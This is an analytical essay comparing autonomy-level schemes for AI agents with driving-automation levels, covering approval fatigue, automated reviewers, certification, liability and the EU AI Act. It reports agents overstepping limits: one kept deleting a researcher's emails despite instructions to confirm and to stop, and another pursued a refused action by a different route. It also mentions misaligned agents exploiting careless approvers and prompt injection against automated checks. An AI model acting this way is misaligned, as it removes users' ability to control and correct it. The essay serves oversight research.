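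Morris and colleagues describe better performance as "unlocking" higher levels of autonomy, but no one is required to use them. A school, for example, might want its pupils to write essays without AI, however good the AI becomes. Their scale emphasizes the working relationship between person and AI, whereas they read Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of 1978 as measuring how much control designers hand to the computer. They agree with Shneiderman that a person can keep a high degree of control over a highly automated system.

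The labels need care. "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy in the same paper.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further in separating autonomy from ability. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. A simple agent that runs unattended therefore has more autonomy than a highly capable one that needs approval before every step. They name each level after the user's role.

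| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Helps when called, and may suggest actions | Makes the plans, runs the whole workflow and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3, consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
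| 4, approver | Works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Decides beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them and supplies passwords |
| 5, observer | Makes every decision | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how the agent handles small decisions. Before writing, the Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while the Level 4 agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user only to approve or reject that choice.

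They treat the tools an agent can use separately from its autonomy, and call this agency. An agent that can use only a calculator, but works through thousands of sums without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with access to a browser, a code editor and a company's files could do far more damage, even if it consults its user constantly and so has a lower level of autonomy.

The roles also work only if people perform them. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will click "yes" without reading, and that a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its user does not share, could exploit this to get risky actions approved. Users may also not know what their role is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

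### Certificates of autonomy

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model and set of tools in a given environment.

The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest that this body could be a government agency like the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit like the evaluation group METR, or a company. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

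They also sketch a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is Level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a person available to approve its actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on down the scale until it passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that completes half of the tasks alone but 85% when somebody answers its requests for approval would be Level 4.

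This test does not quite fit the definition, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the definition concerns how much involvement the agent's designers built in. A poor agent with no means of accepting help would fail every round and receive no level, although by design it belongs at Level 5.

### Permission as a separate grade

An organisation that buys an agent has a different question from its developer, namely how much to let it do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, use two scales. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, and the team gives each grade a nickname based on what the human still has to do:

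- A1, "hands on": the agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it;
- A2, "instructions on": it advises, and people do everything else;
- A3, "eyes on": it carries out several steps under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage;
- A4, "mind on": people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps;
- A5, "mind off": people write the policies, and the agent decides everything within them.

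An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so a C3 agent can be allowed A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable. That depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's actions. A change to code in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier copy, is easy to reverse, but a command to an industrial chemical process may not be, even if an equally capable agent issues it. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

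This separation of ability from authority resembles ordinary management, where a junior employee may be able to sign a contract but not be authorized to. J3016 levels are based on the designer's intention and do not grade permission, which traffic law governs.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) also addresses organisations that use agents. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes six levels that deliberately resemble SAE's. At Level 1 a person approves each action, at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, and at Level 3 the agent acts freely within set boundaries, such as a $1,000 spending limit. Reavis insists that software must enforce those boundaries. A policy that an agent may change only test systems gives little protection if the agent also has the password to the live ones.

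### One coding agent under two settings

Suppose a company buys a coding agent that can edit files, run tests and release new versions of a program. A developer wants to fix a bug that makes an online shop show the wrong delivery dates.

Under the first setting, the developer diagnoses the fault and asks for one change at a time. The agent shows each edit and command and waits for approval before carrying it out. Under the second setting, the developer describes the fault and checks in occasionally while doing other work. The agent finds the cause, edits a separate copy of the program, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It needs approval only to release the result to customers.

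The model and its tools are identical in both cases. The grades below apply each proposal's definitions to this invented example.

| Scale | Approval of every step | Approval of the release only |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance and generality | No change | No change |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | 2, consultant | 4, expert |
| Feng and colleagues | 1, operator | 4, approver |
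| Reavis | 1, assisted | 3, conditional |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A1 | A3 |

Some of these grades are debatable. The second setting is A3 because every edit is reversible, the developer is still supervising and a person controls the release. If the developer stopped supervising or let the agent release its own work, the setting would be A4.

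The second column contains a 3 and two 4s for the same arrangement, so the numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. The names do not carry over either, since "consultant" refers to the AI on DeepMind's autonomy scale but to the user on Feng and colleagues' scale.

The level also describes the setting more than the product. Calling this purchase "a Level 4 agent" would be about as accurate as calling a car with automated valet parking "a Level 4 car". An autonomy certificate would show the agent's highest level, so the agent would need a Level 4 certificate even if the company only ever used the first setting, unless the developer removed the second. After a bad release, an investigator would need to know which setting was on.

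### Profiles and liability

Some researchers adapt the driving levels but treat autonomy as one of several dimensions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) combine an autonomy scale based on SAE's with three other dimensions to profile an agent: how much it can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how general it is. For generality, they discuss the DeepMind levels and report that by those standards the systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI". Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, including autonomy.

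A profile would distinguish the calculator agent from the one with access to a company's files, which a single autonomy level cannot do. But a profile is harder to write into a rule, because a legislature that wanted to require a permit would have to decide which combination of grades triggered it.

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposes a preliminary scale of autonomy to organise discussion of who should pay when an agent causes harm. Its case study is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

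The Act is an attractive model because it makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives and limits the legal responsibility of the person inside. A similar rule for the coding agent might make its developer responsible for what it does between approvals, and the user responsible for what the user approves. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the Act's best-known protection is against criminal charges, whereas Smakman and colleagues are concerned with tort, the part of civil law that covers compensation for harm. Britain handles compensation for automated driving largely through a separate insurance scheme. A government department must also authorise a car before it reaches its user, whereas an agent can be released to the public without such authorisation.

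Others expect the levels themselves to settle who is responsible. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents that manage and analyse data from Level 0 to Level 5. It credits J3016 with "explicitly allocating responsibility between human and machine", and says that at its own Level 4 people "delegate full responsibility and become onlookers". But J3016 allocates tasks and leaves legal responsibility for others to decide. A bank would probably still be responsible to its customers if its Level 4 data agent corrupted their records.

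### Who assigns the level, and what follows

| Proposal | What it grades | Who assigns or uses the grade | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Ability compared with skilled adults, for narrow and general systems | Researchers, until a test exists | A common language; no duties |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The working relationship between person and AI | Designers and users | A list of risks to consider |
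| OpenAI's stages | The company's progress towards AGI | OpenAI | A message to staff and investors |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Anyone who runs the tests | A score, with 100% meaning AGI |
| Feng and colleagues | How much the design involves the user | The developer, checked by an outside body | A certificate with a maximum level |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy and three other dimensions | Researchers and policymakers | A profile to guide governance |
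| Smakman and colleagues | Autonomy, for the purposes of liability | Policymakers and legal researchers | A framework for debating who pays |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | The organisation that uses the agent | Limits on what the agent may do there |
| Reavis | How much people must approve | The organisation that uses the agent | Stricter controls and more senior sign-off at higher levels |

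The Responsible AI Institute, a private body, uses one of these scales, the five user roles, in the risk classification that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. The assessor also scores twelve other aspects of the agent, such as how sensitive its data are and whether people can undo its actions, and a top score on any one of them makes the agent high-risk. An agent that asks before every step can therefore still be rated high-risk if its actions are irreversible.

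That framework is voluntary, and Liu and colleagues describe most of the established guidance on AI risk as voluntary too. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but they think it came too early to take agents into account. J3016 was also voluntary until states such as Nevada and California wrote it into their rules.

### The case against the highest level

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, a position that both Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite. They reason that the risks to people grow as a user gives up more control to an agent, and that the most serious are risks to human safety. On this view, the top level of a scale is something to avoid, whereas Level 5 in driving has usually seemed like the goal.

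Several of the people proposing levels have reservations about the highest one. Reavis includes a Level 5 for completeness but calls it a research question, because the controls to run it safely in a business do not exist yet. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The two exceptions they make are for an agent confined to a simulation or another closed environment, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a person who intervened would only introduce errors.

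The first exception is persuasive if the environment really is closed. The second is weaker because it would leave people unable to correct a system in the cases where they understood it least.

A ban on the top level would also need a careful definition. Feng and colleagues describe two agents trying to earn money, a Level 5 agent that can do so alone and a Level 4 agent that needs a single click of approval. The two pose similar risks, but a developer could comply with a ban on Level 5 by adding an approval button. The agent that does sums in the background is highly autonomous but poses little danger. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents with powerful tools and consequential work, and for those agents it also applies to Level 4 when the person approving requests has stopped reading them.

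## Whether levels for AI repeat the problems of driving levels

Driving levels have caused five recurring problems. Manufacturers assign levels to their own cars, drivers must take over when they haven't been paying attention to the road, people quote a level without the conditions it depends on, they read the numbers as stages in a race, and companies use the levels in advertising. Levels for AI agents could repeat all five. The biggest difference is that an agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway cannot do.

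### Levels assigned by the developer

Tesla told California that its software was Level 2, so its customers' cars needed no testing permits. An agent's developer would have a similar reason to declare a low level if a permit depended on it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to operate, which is close to SAE's use of design intent, so their proposal relies on an outside body to check the developer's claim about the level.

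An agent's level should be easier to check than a car's. Someone watching a Level 2 car cannot tell whether the driver or the system was supposed to notice a ladder in the road. The rule that makes an agent stop for approval is usually in the software that runs the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring that code for the agent's impact and the oversight it is under, without running the agent. An inspector could then show that a label was false before the agent harmed anyone.

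Users can change an AI agent's level after it has been inspected, even in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Shift+Tab switches between modes that ask for approval and modes that mostly do not. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that let some commands run without asking. These users partly design their own level, whereas drivers switch on and off features whose behavior the carmaker has fixed.

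### Approving work that nobody has followed

The best reason to think AI agents avoid the handover problem is that they can wait. Takeover experiments measured how many seconds a driver needs to take back control, but an agent about to delete a file can pause overnight until its user has read the command. But the user still has to understand the command, and people often approve things they don't understand.

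Anthropic's February 2026 study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people use its agents. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

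These users may be supervising competently by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of checking every step. The figures cannot show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 tested this more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt, a message asking the user to approve an action, with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

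The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start of a session. Research on vigilance also gives reason to expect such a fall.

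Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it. This is a reason to ask people to judge the plan rather than every command.

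Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

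People who set the rules beforehand were the least protected. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than people who decided each time. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, people had approved 133.

People who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60% of the harmful ones in Yan's experiment, a much higher share than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, so they had less time to fall into a habit of approving, but the tasks and the harmful actions also differed. Neither result supports a general figure for how well people review agents.

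### Mistakes that appear later

When a car drifts out of its lane, the mistake is obvious within seconds, but a coding agent can write a faulty calculation that passes every test and causes trouble months later, when the person who approved it has forgotten the task.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too general to expose the fault.

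Developers take shortcuts that catch visible failures better than silent ones. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. The developers in that study also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the result. A level based on who approves an action leaves out much of this work. Two teams could use an agent at the same level, and only the one with a good test for a faulty calculation would catch it.

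### Two harmful requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a day and two of them are harmful. The number of harmful requests approved each day is two multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. The last two rows of the table use the rates from Anthropic's experiment for illustration.

| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 a day, or one every five days |
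| 50% | One a day |
| 13.6%, as the paid testers did | 1.7 a day, or about 12 a week |
| 89%, as the automated check did | 0.22 a day, or one every four and a half days |

If two harmful requests arrive each day, a reviewer who catches 90% of them still approves about six in a 30-day month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the approved actions do. Six bad edits in a version-control system are a nuisance, but deleting one customer database could ruin a small company.

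The reviewer's job is also tedious. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, and 99 of every 100 requests would be harmless. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so experience does little to correct the habit.

The calculation assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue with a different approach. If an agent tries the same harmful action in three ways, a reviewer who catches 90% of attempts has a 27% chance of approving at least one. For a reviewer who catches half, the chance is 87.5%. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but a person who has just refused a request may look harder at the next one.

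Repeated approval can also reflect fatigue or a deadline, according to the same study, so a company should not take it as evidence that users trust the agent and want it to have more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains.

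It would help if prompts stated what a command will change and whether the user can undo it. Asking less often might also help, if the agent could carry out harmless, reversible actions without approval and ask only about the rest. But in Yan's results, the standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 without improving protection.

### Agents that check other agents

Companies have started to give the reviewer's job to software. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Auto mode checks actions automatically, letting safe ones proceed and blocking risky ones. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

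Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another AI system, so the approver of a Level 4 agent need not be a person. A company could accurately describe an agent as Level 4 even if no human had approved any of its actions. To reassure customers about human oversight, the company would also have to state who or what approves the agent's actions.

Anthropic's figures strongly support automated checking. In the experiment, the check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone, so the human reviewer added almost nothing.

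Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable because a model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated checking is better than constant requests for permission, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which all 720 such attacks failed against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.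 Willison also doubts that any automatic check could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looks like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

An automated reviewer is not subject to boredom, but it may miss the same problems as the agent it checks, especially if the same company trained both. It also does not fully replace the person, because Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and Claude cannot make progress. The user then has to judge the requests the software rated most suspicious, possibly after hours of not following the work. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in chemical plants in 1983, although a coding agent will wait while the user catches up.

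### An agent's operating domain

People often call a car "Level 4" without mentioning that it can drive itself in only one city. An AI agent's level is even less informative on its own, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask it to do.

Operating limits are easier to enforce in software than on roads, though. A company can give an agent its own copy of a program, withhold the password to the live database and block access to the internet. If they work, these limits form an operating domain that the agent cannot leave by mistake. Zheng and colleagues therefore assess an agent together with the software around it and the organisation that uses it. They would let a less capable system act more freely in a tightly restricted setting.

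Such limits are easier to set on tools than on consequences. In Anthropic's example, the same command to send code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private to the team, but leaks the company's code if it is public. Several harmless steps can also add up to something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. On such a screen, a request to send an email would look different if the agent had already read a salary file.

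A useful description of an agent would have to cover its tools, accounts and data as well as its level. It would be similar to, and equally cumbersome in an advertisement as, the record of functions that shipping regulators adopted in place of their four degrees of autonomy.

### A deleted inbox and a wrong fare

Yan describes an AI safety researcher who connected an agent to a real email inbox and told it to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when the researcher told it to. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the instruction should have made the researcher an approver, at Level 4 or below. In practice, the researcher had less control than an observer at Level 5, who can still switch the agent off.

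The instruction failed because it was only a message to the model, and no separate software blocked the deletions until the researcher confirmed them. Any dispute over the lost messages would be about who should have prevented the deletions. The researcher chose to connect a real inbox, and the agent's developers could have built a confirmation step that the model could not skip. The intended level would help show what the researcher expected, but it would not settle which of them was at fault.

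In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ruled on a simpler case, in which an AI system gave wrong information. The airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

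The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling depended on who had offered the service and whether the customer had reasonably relied on it, not on the chatbot's degree of autonomy.

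The case involved a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned a customer who had no control over the chatbot. Someone who instructs an agent, sets its permissions and approves its actions is in a position closer to a driver's, and a court might divide the fault as the Florida jury did between George McGee and Tesla. Such a user could also become a moral crumple zone if a court treated clicking "approve" while tired as informed consent.

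### How the EU's AI Act treats autonomy

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It does not number those levels or attach duties to each. The duties depend mainly on what the system is used for and on each party's role in supplying or using it.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent that ranks job applicants normally counts as high-risk, whether it works alone or asks a recruiter to confirm each ranking. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses it at work, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The system's level of autonomy affects how much oversight is required, as do its risks and the context in which it is used. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation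 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

This removes part of the incentive to declare a low level, because a provider cannot escape the rules for recruitment by adding an approval button. The provider could still describe its product as intended for something else, so the Act still depends on how providers describe their own intentions. But it defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's sales materials and public statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. If California had applied that rule to driving automation, Tesla's promises about self-driving cars would have counted from the start, along with its lawyers' letters.

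General-purpose agents fit this scheme less well, because their makers do not intend them for any one use. A deployer that uses such an agent for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, even if it knows little about how the model works. An agent that deletes a company's files while fixing a website may not fall into any high-risk category, even though it has caused serious harm.

### Higher grades as goals or as warnings

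Numbered stages of AI encourage people to see the highest as the goal, as they have with Level 5 driving. Permission scales should be less prone to this, since a company that keeps an agent at a low level has not failed at anything. Zheng and colleagues allow an agent's permitted level to be lowered without reassessing what it can do.

Companies still face strong pressure to give AI more autonomy. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy people give them, which makes caution sound like unused capacity. It also reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. A company that wants those gains will raise the level even if the scale describes it neutrally.

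AI companies also use capability thresholds, where a higher grade is a warning. Each threshold is a dangerous ability that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rating means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

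OpenAI's threshold differs from an SAE level in two useful ways. First, it depends on what the model can do, whatever its makers intend, and people outside the company can test that. A carmaker can assign Level 4 to a prototype that still drives badly, but a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even if OpenAI designed it to write contracts. Second, the threshold has consequences before release.

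The company still writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results, so it has a reason to rate a model just below a threshold. OpenAI accepted a delay in this case, which is some evidence that the thresholds influence its decisions, though customers also learn from a "critical" rating how powerful the model is. Regulators had little power to require a delay. The American government examined Astra under a voluntary framework that does not require approval before release, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

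### The AGI clause

AGI, a different kind of label, had contractual consequences for several years. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI technologies", so reaching AGI would limit what Microsoft had paid for. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the two companies then tried to define the term.

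| Date | How the agreement treated AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence covers technology developed before AGI |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI may declare AGI, but an independent expert panel must verify it |
| April 2026 | Payments and licences run to fixed dates, whatever the technology can do |

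Lawyers could argue for years about whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires it to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That may be why the companies used profit as the test instead. Profit is easier to verify, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. A system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply, while a much narrower system with no rivals could earn $100 billion.

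The expert panel was a better idea, and resembles the outside certifier that Feng and colleagues propose for agents. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, Microsoft stood to lose its exclusive rights, the revenue-share payments and its access to research methods if the panel confirmed AGI. But the companies had already protected the most valuable part of the deal, Microsoft's licence to models and products, which ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI.

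OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and the panel would have had to choose between them without a test that researchers agreed on. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the terms in Microsoft (2026), Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

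Fixed dates suit a contract because both sides can plan around them and neither gains by stretching a definition. They don't work as a safety rule, because an AI system may develop a dangerous ability before the date. A capability threshold is better for safety, and it avoids the panel's difficulty because testers only have to check for one ability, not general intelligence.

Just over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which a company can now use without consequence.

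The timing supports Siegler, since a formal declaration a year earlier could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars. But Astra was a much stronger model than its predecessors, and Brockman may have used the phrase because he believed it.

The term "AGI" would be hard to regulate the way Britain has regulated "self-driving". A British official can check whether a car has an authorisation, but no authority certifies AGI, and the definitions in use differ on whether it requires the ability to act alone. Customers also can't tell from the term what they should do. A company deciding whether Astra may change its live systems unsupervised would learn more from the "critical" cybersecurity rating, a list of the accounts the agent can access and a test of whether its approval step works than from the term "AGI".
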